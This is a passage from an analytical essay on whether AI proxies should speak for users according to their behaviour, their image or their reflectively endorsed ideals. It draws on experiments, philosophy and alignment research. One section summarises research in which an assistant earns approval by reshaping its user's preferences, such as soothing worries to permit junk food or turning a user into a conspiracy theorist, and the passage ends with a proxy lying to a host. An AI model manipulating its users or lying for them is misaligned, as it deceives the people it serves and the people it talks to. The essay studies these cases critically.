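The philosopher Peter Singer, known for his work on animals and global poverty, is one of the few people to have approved a public chatbot of himself and then discussed in print how it differs from him. Sankalpa Ghose built the chatbot from Singer's writings and interviews. In *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025), the philosopher Matti Häyry interviews it about whether a tiny roundworm can suffer and what that would mean for research. Häyry, who knows Singer, found talking to the chatbot much like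 talking to him, but thought it was more evasive on difficult issues. Singer agreed that it was less ready than he is to state a firm opinion or argue back.

This softness affected the substance of the chatbot's answers as well as their style. Singer would have said more clearly that a roundworm probably can't feel pain. When Häyry remarked that nobody is allowed to expose other people to disgusting smells, the chatbot called this an important question of consistency. Singer would have objected that farting in public isn't a crime. He would also have argued against Häyry's negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is what matters morally. A reader who had only the chatbot's answers could think Singer was more sympathetic to these ideas than he is.

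In *Is that what I think like?*, Ghose explains that he himself instructed the chatbot to be friendly at all times, and he describes the result as a portrait of Singer from a welcoming angle. He also had reason to be cautious, because some users try to get the chatbot to make controversial statements that don't represent Singer's views. After reading an earlier conversation, Singer had asked for changes in the other direction, saying that his own writing was more direct and that he never used the word "delves".

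Häyry (2025), in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, wonders whether the chatbot might sometimes be more faithful to Singer's published work than Singer is. The chatbot had become more cautious than Singer about research on roundworms, and perhaps his books support that caution. Singer (2025), in *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, replies that he can always say his earlier writings were mistaken and explain why, though readers are free to prefer the chatbot's answer. Most users would find it harder to keep track of what their proxies say. Singer's colleagues published a conversation with his chatbot and asked him what he thought of it, while Maya would have to search through her messages.

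Singer also thinks Ghose was right to make the chatbot less confrontational at first. He expresses himself more strongly to a colleague than to a high school student, almost without noticing, and the chatbot often can't tell which it is talking to. He suggests that it could ask people about their background and adjust its answers. So although the chatbot is friendlier than Singer is with Häyry, whom he has known since at least 1992, it may not be friendlier than he is with strangers.

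## Is a person better off with a proxy built on their ideals?

People who want a proxy that is better than they are wouldn't necessarily benefit from having one. A proxy could use Maya's ideals to help her live up to them, for example by steering her towards the dinners she wishes she went to, or it could tell other people that she already lives up to them. The largest relevant experiment tested something like the first use.

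### Recommending what people wish they read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, began by showing 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. Participants rated how much they actually wanted to read each article, how much they would ideally want to read it, and how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers trained models on these answers to predict both kinds of preference for ten of the articles, using only a person's reading and saving intentions for the other 42.

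Then 6,488 new people responded to the 42 posts, and the system recommended one of the ten remaining articles to each of them. Depending on the group, it picked the article it predicted the person would actually most want to read, the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, or one at random. It was more likely to pick personal finance tips when it used ideal preferences and a paternity scandal when it used actual ones. The ideal and actual picks were often the same, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed.

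| | Served actual preferences | Served ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All these differences are statistically significant. Everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who had turned it down, so the later ratings don't come only from willing readers.

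The benefit was modest. Even people who got their ideal article rated how much better off they felt slightly below the midpoint of the scale. They answered right after reading, so we don't know whether the finance tips later saved them money. Following their ideals also required fairly little sacrifice. In the first group's ratings, the ideal article scored about 15 points out of 100 higher than the alternative on how much people would ideally want to read it, and only about four points lower on how much they actually wanted to. People might be less grateful for a system that required them to give up something they badly wanted.

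People's ideals may also be more alike than their everyday tastes. Recommending the article with the highest average ideal rating to everyone would have scored 65 out of 100, and personalizing raised this only to 68. For actual preferences, personalizing raised the score from 52 to 59. If many users would ideally be warm, punctual and well read, proxies built on their ideals could sound much the same. Matz, Horton and Goethals found a related problem when they had AI agents make choices for 1,000 American social media users. Even the personalized agent shifted people's choices towards more popular options.

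### Better reading and better impressions

These results support a proxy that serves Maya's ideal self. If she wishes she saw her old friend more often, the proxy could put his invitation at the top of her inbox and suggest an evening when she isn't usually tired. She might accept fewer suggestions than if it offered her quiet nights at home, and she might enjoy some of the evenings less but still think they were better spent.

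The results don't by themselves support a proxy that makes her look better to other people. Participants said what they would ideally read, rather than what they would like others to think they read, and no one else saw their choices. They also read the article themselves. If the system had instead posted praise for a pensions article in their names while they read about the paternity scandal, their friends might have been impressed, but the experiment didn't test whether participants would have felt better off.

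Of the people offered their ideal article, 60% would have preferred one picked at random from the ten. Many of them would never have read the ideal article if the experiment hadn't required it. Similarly, Maya's proxy could accept a dinner because it fits her ideals, and she could still cancel on Saturday afternoon, after her friend has bought the food.

### Being oneself on Facebook

A study of Facebook users comes closer to the question of projecting a better image. Bailey, Matz and colleagues (2020), in *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, analysed data from 10,560 people who had taken a personality test and reported how satisfied they were with their lives. The researchers compared each person's self-ratings on five traits with a computer's predictions from the pages they had liked (for 9,237 people) or from their status updates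 (for 3,215). They then calculated a score for authenticity:

authenticity = −√(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

Here xᵢ is the person's own rating on trait i and yᵢ is the computer's prediction, both measured relative to other users, and Σ adds up the squared differences for the five traits. A perfect match scores zero, and larger gaps give more negative scores. If Maya's ratings differed from the predictions by 1 each on extraversion and agreeableness and matched on the other three traits, she would score about −1.41.

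People with higher authenticity scores were slightly more satisfied with their lives. When the predictions came from likes, each additional standard deviation of authenticity was associated with 0.113 standard deviations more satisfaction. This fell to 0.050 after Bailey and colleagues controlled for people's personality traits and for how unusual their personalities were overall. When the predictions came from status updates, the same controls reduced the association from 0.085 to 0.032.

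One likely reason for the drop is neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. It was by far the strongest predictor of low satisfaction, and *Navigating virtual selves* reports that research fairly consistently links it to false or idealized self-presentation. Anxious people may be both less satisfied and less like their profiles, without either causing the other.

To test cause and effect, Bailey and colleagues asked students and other social media users to post authentically for one week and in an idealized way for another, in random order. They had planned for 200 participants but had only 90 when the pandemic closed their laboratory. After the first week, the two groups didn't differ in well-being. They also rated their own authenticity almost identically (5.56 and 5.55 out of 7), so the instructions had apparently changed very little.

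When the researchers compared each person's two weeks, people reported better moods and more positive feelings after the authentic one. Both results were only just statistically significant, and life satisfaction didn't change. The instructions also told participants which kind of posting to do, and contrasted being "authentic, real, or true" with being "popular or pleasing to others", which may have hinted at which week should feel better.

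### What the gap measures

Bailey and colleagues assume that any gap between people's profiles and their self-ratings comes from trying to look better, because few people would try to look worse. But *The Role of False Self-Presentation and Social Comparison in Excessive Social Media Use* points out that some people deliberately present themselves negatively online, often to get sympathy or support.

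A bigger problem is that the computer's predictions were often wrong. On average, they correlated with people's self-ratings at 0.56 when based on likes and 0.41 when based on status updates. Someone who loves parties but mostly likes pages about gardening would count as inauthentic, even if she never thought about how her likes looked. Her self-rating could also be wrong, since friends are better judges of some traits. The researchers acknowledge that poor self-knowledge could cause a gap, but their score can't distinguish it from deliberate idealization or a bad prediction.

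The direction of the gap also matters. Bailey and colleagues separated people who rated themselves more favourably than their Facebook activity suggested from people who rated themselves less favourably. Surprisingly, only the first kind of gap was associated with lower well-being. Someone who idealizes herself online should usually have the second kind, because her profile looks better than she thinks she is.

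So the study is weak evidence that an idealized proxy would make Maya unhappy. If anything, it is a reason to worry about proxies that undersell their users, for example by making someone who thinks of herself as lively sound dull. That worry is also speculative, because people may overrate themselves for reasons unrelated to Facebook.

### Coming to believe one's own presentation

An idealized image might help a user if she came to resemble it. Psychologists call it identity shift when people come to see themselves as they have presented themselves to others. *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments* (Gonzales and Hancock, 2008) tested whether this happens online.

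They asked 76 students to present themselves as either extraverted or introverted while answering four questions about their lives, on topics such as family holidays and time with friends, and encouraged them to use real examples from their past. Half wrote anonymously in a private document. The others wrote on what they believed was a public blog, where they also gave their name, age, course, home town and hall of residence. Afterwards, all the students privately rated what they were really like, from 10 (very introverted) to 110 (very extraverted).

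Among the bloggers, those who had played extraverts averaged 77 and those who had played introverts averaged 63. Among the private writers, those who had played extraverts averaged 71 and those who had played introverts averaged 81, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Gonzales and Hancock explain the result by public commitment. In their account, people feel bound by a version of themselves that others may have seen, and adjust their view of themselves to match.

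This is less encouraging for Maya than it sounds, because she wants to become more sociable. Playing an introvert in public instead of in private lowered students' scores by about 17 points, but playing an extravert in public raised them by only about five, which could easily be chance. The students also rated themselves only once, immediately after writing, so the experiment can't show how far anyone moved or whether the change lasted. (The researchers tried to prevent a lasting change by asking students to remember times when they had behaved in the opposite way.) The effect may also depend on the setting. *The identity shift effect may not extend to virtual reality environments* (Dolan, 2020) reports research in which a virtual reality experience didn't seem to be enough to produce it.

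A proxy would also take over the work that the students did in searching their memories for times when they had been outgoing and describing them. Maya might never see what her proxy writes. *Rewriting the Self* describes research suggesting that people feel they own something when they have put effort into it, controlled it and become familiar with it, all of which weaken when AI writes for them. People also tend to blame the AI when a message goes badly. If Maya can tell herself that the proxy wrote a message, she has less reason to live up to what it says.

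Maya's friends' expectations could still push her to match her proxy, as the participants interviewed by Liu and colleagues predicted. The researchers draw on a theory of identity which holds that when people's behaviour conflicts with how they see themselves or with their relationships, they try to correct one or the other. They count a clone's behaviour as part of its owner's. Maya could become as warm as her proxy, but it would be easier to tell the proxy to be less warm, or to confess to her friend that she hadn't written the messages.

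Nobody in these studies had a proxy that spoke for them over time, but *Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes a prototype that could help test part of the question. The user speaks through an avatar in virtual reality, and an AI system then continues in a clone of her voice. In the planned experiment, the AI will repeat what she said, improve it or argue for the opposite conclusion, in either her cloned voice or a robotic one, and she will rate how far the words felt like hers. Zhang and colleagues worry that long-term users of such systems could lose track of which words were their own. Maya might then come to believe in her proxy's version of her after all, by mistaking its messages for hers.

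### Learning from a better self

An idealized copy can also talk to its user instead of to her friends. *AI Twin* tested this with 20 Korean adults who were learning English. Each learner did a spoken role play, such as ordering coffee, with an AI partner. If a learner said "I want one hot latte... medium size", the twin would say "Can I have a medium hot latte?" in a clone of the learner's voice, and the partner would reply to that. Every learner also tried a version with a neutral American voice and one that gave written corrections.

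Learners enjoyed both spoken versions more than written correction. On a six-point measure of emotional engagement, they averaged 4.83 with their own voice, 4.77 with the neutral voice and 4.03 with written correction. The difference between the two voices wasn't significant, so most of the benefit seems to have come from hearing a better sentence without a list of mistakes. Even so, 13 of the 20 learners chose their own voice as the most motivating. One said hearing it made them think they could speak like that if they polished their English a little more.

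Some learners preferred the neutral voice to the ideal self as a role model because they disliked their own voice or wanted to sound like a native speaker. One said of the neutral voice, "I envy her". Another learner felt timid when they heard how far their own English was from the twin's. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone's English improved. When asked which version best supported learning, nine learners chose the twin and nine chose written correction. Learners also said they participated more carefully when the system corrected them in writing.

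*Leveraging AI-Generated Emotional Self-Voice to Nudge People towards their Ideal Selves* (Fang, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether cloned voices could help people pursue personal goals. Sixty participants described a goal they had failed to reach and a habit they were struggling to form, then how their ideal self would be in each situation. One group heard an AI-written response from that ideal self in their own voice, another read the response, and the third only imagined one. Confidence, motivation, resilience and commitment to the goal rose in all three groups, though confidence and motivation ended up highest among those who heard the voice. The study measured how participants felt about their goals, not whether they reached them.

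*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured what people achieved. Every day for a week, 28 people did wall-sits and crunches until they couldn't continue. Before exercising, one group watched videos of themselves doing the exercises well, made by putting their faces on a fitter person's body. Another group heard encouragement in their own cloned voices, and a third got ordinary instructions. The voice had no reliable benefit, and many participants found it funny or distracting. The video helped with crunches but not reliably with wall-sits.

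In a four-week follow-up with 31 people, those who watched the videos kept performing better than those who didn't, but they improved more slowly after about two weeks. More than half of the participants had dropped out by the end. The people who got only ordinary instructions also improved a lot during the first week, presumably mostly through practice. Each day they added about 13% of their first-day time to their wall-sits.

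### Practice and performance

In all these studies, the better self was meant to encourage or teach the user. A proxy can instead act for the user, who may then not change at all. Watching a fitter version of herself could persuade Maya to try another wall-sit, but her legs wouldn't get stronger if that version did the exercise for her.

The same applies to social skills. Shirvani and colleagues showed potential users a scenario in which someone is nervous about a networking event and doubts they can start a conversation. The person's clone acts as an "inner coach", reassuring them and suggesting a specific strategy, but they still have to walk up to a stranger. If a proxy made the introductions by message, they might meet more people but be just as nervous about the next event.

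A proxy can perform for someone and give them practice in the same conversation. The AI partner in *AI Twin* replied to the improved sentence, so a learner could get the latte without asking for it properly. One learner said it was easy to think "ah, okay" and move on. Asking the learner to repeat the improved sentence before the conversation continued would have made them practice it. Maya's proxy could similarly suggest a warmer reply to her friend and leave her to write it.

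Delegating a message can also lead a person to practice their ideal. If Maya wants to be more sociable and lets her proxy accept a dinner invitation, her friend will expect her, and Fang and colleagues cite research that links this kind of social accountability to achieving goals. Maya still has to go to the dinner and spend three hours being sociable. A proxy that kept up a lively correspondence so that she never had to see anyone might give her friend a better impression of her, but it would do much less to help her become sociable.

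Some ideals don't require the user to change. If Maya wants her difficult uncle to get a birthday message every year, a proxy can make sure he does. If she wants to be someone who remembers his birthday, the proxy can't do that for her, though it could remind her the day before. Her proxy would have to ask which she meant, and she may not have thought about it.

In dating, the difference between a person and their idealised proxy is hard to avoid. Constructor University's *Love at first prompt?* describes interviews in which people who used ChatGPT to write flirtatious messages could feel that they were finally expressing their true selves, only to have an awkward first date. Maya's proxy might have been charming for three weeks, but she would arrive at the restaurant without having practised being charming herself.

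## What would a person endorse on reflection, and can a proxy find out?

In their reading experiment, Khambatta and colleagues took people's ideals as stated. A proxy aiming for reflective endorsement has to work out whether a person would still hold an ideal, such as Maya's wish to be more sociable, after reflecting on it. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to test this, and some AI researchers have tried to write the test as a formula.

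### Wanting to want something

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. On Saturday afternoon Maya has a first-order desire to go to dinner and another to stay on the sofa. If she wants the desire to go to dinner to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

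Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. He takes the drug anyway, and Frankfurt says his will isn't free because it isn't the will he wants to have. A "wanton" addict has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He may reason well about how to get what he wants, but he never asks whether it is worth wanting.

The addict and the wanton might take the drug equally often. A proxy that learns only from behaviour can't tell them apart, so in effect it treats every user as a wanton and supports whichever desire the user usually acts on. Frankfurt's distinction gives the proxy a reason to take Maya's word into account when she says she wishes she didn't cancel, even though she keeps cancelling.

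A second-order desire isn't necessarily wiser than a first-order one. Maya may wish she liked parties only because her mother thinks she should, and if she realised that, she might endorse her desire to stay on the sofa. According to Frankfurt, a second-order volition doesn't have to be moral either. Maya could want her desire to seem in demand to determine what she does.

### A better-informed Maya

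Ideal-advisor theories are attempts to separate good wishes from bad ones by adding information. In the simplest version, what is good for Maya is whatever she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. But a fully informed Maya wouldn't want to ask what time dinner starts, because she would already know, and the real Maya needs to ask. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what the informed Maya would want the real one to want. The informed Maya acts as an advisor who understands herself and her circumstances fully and vividly, and makes no errors of reasoning. She might know that the real Maya is always exhausted by Saturday, and want her to suggest Sunday lunch.

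David Sobel raised several objections to such theories in 1994. A person's outlook changes, so an informed Maya at 30 might give different advice from an informed Maya at 50. Sobel also argues that people have to live some lives to judge them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The advisor might therefore have to live each possible life in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and then recover all her memories at the end. But remembering life as a hermit while also remembering life as a socialite may be nothing like having been a hermit, and the procedure might drive her mad. Finally, Sobel worries that an advisor who had experienced perfection might regard Maya's ordinary life as we would regard life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

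Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person might not care about what her advisor cares about. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to empathise with the friends to understand fully how this makes them feel, but if she lacks that empathy, she may be unmoved by what the advisor wants. Likewise, an advisor who vividly grasped what it is like to cook for someone who cancels at five o'clock might want Maya never to cancel again. If Maya feels only slightly guilty about cancelling, that advice might not seem to apply to her.

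Rosati also doubts that the advisor could exist. To compare a life of sympathy for others with a life of obtuseness, the advisor would have to appreciate both from the inside, and anyone that adaptable would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisors who know everything about the options. Even Rosati might accept an advisor who knew only what Maya is capable of knowing. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions" in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. For Maya, that could be a quiet Sunday morning with her calendar open. For a proxy, reflective endorsement roughly means what Maya would endorse in those conditions. This standard is practical because she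 can sometimes sit down on a Sunday morning and answer questions, but she can still be wrong, for example about how much her friend minds when she cancels.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The idea entered AI alignment in 2004, when the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Very roughly, a superintelligent AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, as far as those wishes agreed. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asks whether the philosophers' objections also apply to a version of CEV for a single person.

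In a comment on that essay, Yudkowsky explains that an engineer needs a procedure as well as a definition. Telling a chess program to make good moves doesn't help, even if you add that a good move is wise and well informed. The program needs a test of winning that it can compute, so that it can search for moves that come close to passing. Telling a proxy to do what Maya would endorse on reflection has the same problem, because the instruction doesn't include a test the proxy can compute.

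In Yudkowsky's procedure, an AI starts with a model that predicts a person's decisions. It separates her values from her beliefs, replaces her beliefs with more accurate ones, and runs the model again. If she is about to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water, the original model predicts that she will drink it, and the corrected model predicts that she will ask for water. A proxy could do something similar with a calendar. If Maya is about to accept a dinner on the 14th because she has forgotten that she will be in Portugal, the proxy can correct her belief that she is free without changing her values.

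Most of Maya's cancellations don't come from such a simple mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies here, because behaviour alone can't separate a person's values from her errors. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that getting coherent advice from it isn't trivial.

Yudkowsky also replies to Sobel that if Maya's informed selves disagree, the AI could model many of them and let them settle the matter in a kind of parliament, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another commenter asks why a parliament should be acceptable for conflicts within one person when it isn't accepted as the final answer to conflicts between people. Asking Maya the same question on several different days might be a simpler substitute, but the proxy would still need a rule for combining her answers.

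Yudkowsky would rather have the AI judge possible futures by his current values than require him to live every life in order to judge it. He notes that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and that this is no reason to give him any. Relying on current values avoids the need for amnesia, but it also gives Maya's current values authority over later ones that she might have good reasons to adopt. If she now thinks that an evening with her difficult uncle is always wasted, the proxy would discount a future in which she had come to like him.

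### The good person deep down

The proxy's designer may have views about what Maya would want on reflection, but psychologists have found a bias in this kind of judgement. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that participants were more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. For example, people tend to think a man's true self has emerged if he stops cheating his customers, but are less likely to think so if he starts. Readers of *A Christmas Carol* similarly feel that Scrooge discovers who he really is when he becomes generous, although he has been a miser for years.

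Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the three original studies with 803 Americans and again found this difference between good and bad changes. On a forced-choice question, the effect was still substantial but about half as large as in the original study. Whether the change was good or bad explained about 20% of the variation in answers that other factors in the analysis did not explain, compared with 39% originally.

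Observers' own values also affected what they considered a person's true self. In one study, liberals and conservatives read the same description of a man who believed homosexuality was wrong but desired other men. Liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to attribute the belief to it.

This is a problem for anyone who has to decide which of Maya's wishes are deep and which are obstacles. A designer who thinks friendship is the best thing in life will tend to see the dinners as what she really wants and the sofa as a lapse, while one who admires solitude might see her as a quiet person under social pressure. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses evidence that moral judgements also affect whether observers think someone has shown weakness of will.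 This matters because a system would use normative assumptions like "weakness of will" to separate Maya's goals from her mistakes.

These experiments tested people, but a language model trained on people's writing may well have picked up the same habit. It would then tend to describe every user as considerate deep down and keen to see her friends. That description will sometimes be right, since plenty of people do wish they were kinder. But if a proxy's account of Maya's deeper wishes matches what its developers would consider a good life, she should ask for the evidence.

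### Making up one's mind

So far I have assumed that Maya already has deeper wishes for someone to find.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, often only when they have to choose.

They call preference a "thin" concept because it ranks one option above another without giving a reason. Concepts such as helpfulness, honesty and beauty are "thick" because they describe something as well as praise it. Suppose a proxy has a record that Maya preferred a picnic to a party. It can't tell from that alone whether she would like a boat trip. But if the record includes her reason, that she could talk to one person at a time, the proxy can check how many people the boat holds.

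Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately. She then weighs the values against each other, as far as she can in that situation, and finally decides. Dinner with the old friend might do well on loyalty and badly on rest, so Maya has to work out how much each matters this week.

Sometimes weighing two options doesn't produce a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom. You might prefer neither without being indifferent between them. Maya could face a smaller version of this if her sister and her old friend both needed her on the same evening. A proxy trying to work out what she would endorse on reflection might then be looking for an answer that doesn't exist until she decides.

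Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think behaviour can be informative. They favour models of "resource rationality", which treat many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and attention. Such models give more weight to decisions people deliberate over for longer, and may rule out some of the absurd explanations that troubled Armstrong and Mindermann. If Maya spent two days considering the trip to Portugal and two seconds declining a party, the proxy would learn more about what she values from her answer about Portugal.

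But they don't think an AI assistant should simply satisfy its user's preferences, even carefully inferred ones, because preferences change and conflict. They propose aligning it with standards for a good assistant that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good human assistant knows a lot about what her employer wants, and knows when to ask.

### Choosing the date of judgement

The way a question is asked can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite classic experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when researchers gave its survival rate instead of its mortality rate, although the odds were the same. They conclude that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, and that alignment should include limits on this influence.

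In their model, θₜ stands for a person's preferences at time t, from passing urges to lasting values. A trajectory, τ, is the whole course of events up to a final time T, including what the AI does and how the person's beliefs and preferences change. One of their limits concerns reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

D measures how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back on the course of events with the preferences she has at time T. D is high if she thinks some readily available alternative would have been better. ε (epsilon) is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

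Suppose Maya's proxy spends the autumn accepting her old friend's dinners and declining large parties. Let D run from 0 to 10, with a tolerance of 3. At the end of November, after a hard month at work, she wishes she had spent more evenings at home, and D is 6. By January she has rested, and the friend has helped her through a miserable Christmas, so D is 1. In June she is looking for a new job and wishes she had met more people at those parties, so D is 5. The proxy fails in November, passes in January and fails in June, although Maya is judging the same autumn each time.

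Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this dependence, calling their condition "horizon-relative", and mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a period. Maya's three scores average 4, so the proxy would fail, but if the period began in January, the average would be 3 and the proxy would just pass. Someone therefore has to choose the period, which raises Sobel's problem of too many advisors again. The proxy also has to answer the friend in September, before any of these later Mayas exists, so it can only guess what they would say.

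Kanwal and Tran also limit how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the AI. The AI must not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open, which for a proxy might mean writing "let me get back to you tomorrow" instead of accepting. The paper is a theoretical sketch and leaves open how to measure D, where to set the limits and which baseline to use.

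### Winning approval by changing the judge

A cap on influence is necessary because a system can earn a person's endorsement by changing her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat vegetables, so the assistant soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling fine about it and approving of the assistant, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

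Carroll and colleagues model such cases by letting the reward function, which scores what the AI does, change along with the person. Because the AI's actions can affect both the world and how the person scores it, a designer must choose which version of the person's scores to use. In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If the designer uses the score Bob gives at each step, the total is positive from the third step. If the designer uses the final Bob's scores throughout, the total is positive from the first step, because he approves even of having been converted.

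Here is a version for Maya, with invented numbers. Her proxy can arrange dinners, which she scores at 5 a month. Or it can turn down almost everything and keep telling her how much quiet evenings suit her. At first she scores this at −5 a month, but after one month she has come round to it and scores it at 8. Over five months, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Dinners | Quiet evenings |
|---|---|---|
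| Maya as she was at the start | 25 | −25 |
| Maya as she is each month | 25 | 27 |
| Maya as she is at the end | 25 | 40 |

A system trained on either of the last two totals would learn to keep her at home, even if nobody intended it, and she may sincerely say that the proxy understands her. Kanwal and Tran's endorsement condition also relies on the final Maya's judgment, so on its own it would have the same weakness.

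Letting the original Maya judge everything isn't safe either. Carroll and colleagues warn of lock-in, where the system holds people to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown, which can also make them miserable. They use an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. If Maya's wish to be sociable is like that, a proxy that served it could fill her calendar with evenings she dreads.

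Regularly retraining the proxy on Maya's latest preferences wouldn't necessarily help, because if she had come to prefer quiet evenings, she would ask for more of them. The mathematics also can't show whether the change was bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different interpretation of the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. The proxy might have isolated Maya, or helped her stop pretending to enjoy dinners.

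Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. One, a category in which they include CEV, relies on a single privileged set of preferences. All eight either risk encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be useful. The most cautious allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, the AI could only do nothing. A proxy often doesn't have even that option, because the friend will probably take an unanswered invitation as a no.

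These toy models show why a user's high approval rating after a year is weak evidence that a proxy represents the person she was when she switched it on. They don't show that any existing proxy has changed its user as the models describe. It would help to know what she wanted beforehand, and whether she still approves when she sees which invitations the proxy declined.

### Sixteen minutes of reflection

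A proxy could also ask its user to reflect now, instead of predicting what she would say if she did. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this through conversation. In their first study, 21 people at a Canadian university watched a blue character collect apples and rubbish on a small grid, where three other characters each had an orchard. Participants had to teach the system to recognise when the blue character was behaving respectfully.

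The system showed each person a few contrasting examples and asked whether the behaviour was respectful and why. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others to consider. For instance, someone who cared only about trespassing might wonder whether picking up rubbish also mattered. Participants could revise their answers, and seven did. The system then asked about the example with the most uncertain classification, and used the whole conversation to classify new examples. The conversation took 16 minutes on average.

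Afterwards, participants labelled 50 scenes themselves, and Blair and colleagues tested the system's predictions on 20 of them. It scored 68%, while guessing would score 50%. A version that got people's explanations without the reflective conversation scored 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The conversation raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, though with so few people the true gain could be from about 4 to 27 points.

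Participants understood respect in very different ways. One considered only whether the blue character stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. A conventional model trained on everyone's labels together scored 48%, no better than guessing, so a general idea of respect would have worked badly for these people.

The gain from reflection is hard to interpret because participants labelled the scenes after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people moving towards the system's ideas, a mild form of the problem Carroll and colleagues describe. Collecting labels before the conversation, or a month later, would have helped to separate learning from persuasion.

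Reflection wasn't always the best method either. In the car study, a simple model trained on 30 of each person's decisions reached 79%, compared with 65% for the conversation, which used only six examples. Some participants said they had decided difficult cases by instinct or "vibes", which may have been hard to explain to the system.

GPT-3.5 is old, and a newer model would probably ask better questions. Maya's proxy might notice that she turned down a party but accepted a picnic, and ask whether the reason was the number of people or who was hosting. It should ask before offering its own theory, because if it began with "I think you find large groups draining", she might agree just because that sounded perceptive.

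### Speaking before she has

Even if a proxy could perfectly predict what Maya would endorse, acting on that prediction might not count as speaking for her. Railton's advisor only gives advice, so Maya can hear that she ought to see her friend more often, agree, and still stay at home. A proxy that writes "Yes, and I'll really be there this time" makes a promise in her name before she has heard the advice.

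Being right about someone doesn't by itself give you the authority to speak for her. Maya's sister may know that Maya would be happier if she left her job, and Maya may agree a year later. But if her sister sent in Maya's resignation today, Maya still wouldn't have resigned. Frankfurt's account suggests a reason. A person has a second-order volition by caring which of her desires she acts on, and she may not care yet even if someone correctly predicts that she would.

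People act on each other's unspoken wishes all the time, and they can do so without a theory of who the other person really is. A good assistant corrects a wrong date without asking, and may hold back an angry email until the morning. Maya would hardly complain that these weren't her words. Her aim is already clear in the first case, and she can still send the email in the second.

The case is different when the proxy acts on an ideal that Maya has never expressed. Suppose it concludes from her messages that she would, on reflection, want to make peace with a cousin she hasn't spoken to for six years, and it sends him a warm note in her name. It may be right, and she may be grateful. But when the cousin replies that he has been hoping to hear from her, he is answering something she didn't say. If the proxy had shown her the note first, she could have sent it herself or told the proxy why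 she stopped speaking to him.

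## What does a proxy owe the people it talks to?

Maya's old friend has to decide by Friday whether to buy food for two, so he mainly wants to know whether she will come. None of the four alignment targets guarantees that he will find out, because all of them are about Maya.

If the proxy copied Maya's behaviour or followed her stated preferences, her host could end up cooking for a guest who cancels. If it served her image, he could get a false excuse. Following what she would endorse on reflection should treat him better, since she probably wants to be honest with him. But she could also decide, after calm thought, that he should never learn she finds his boat dull.

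The man talking to Maya's proxy isn't entitled to know everything about her. She can keep her health, her money and her opinion of boats private, but at some point withholding things from him becomes deception.

### Lies, selection and tact

Suppose Maya is free on Saturday but would rather stay at home. Her proxy could lie and write, "I can't, I've already got two dinners on Saturday." The recipient would believe something false because the message stated it.

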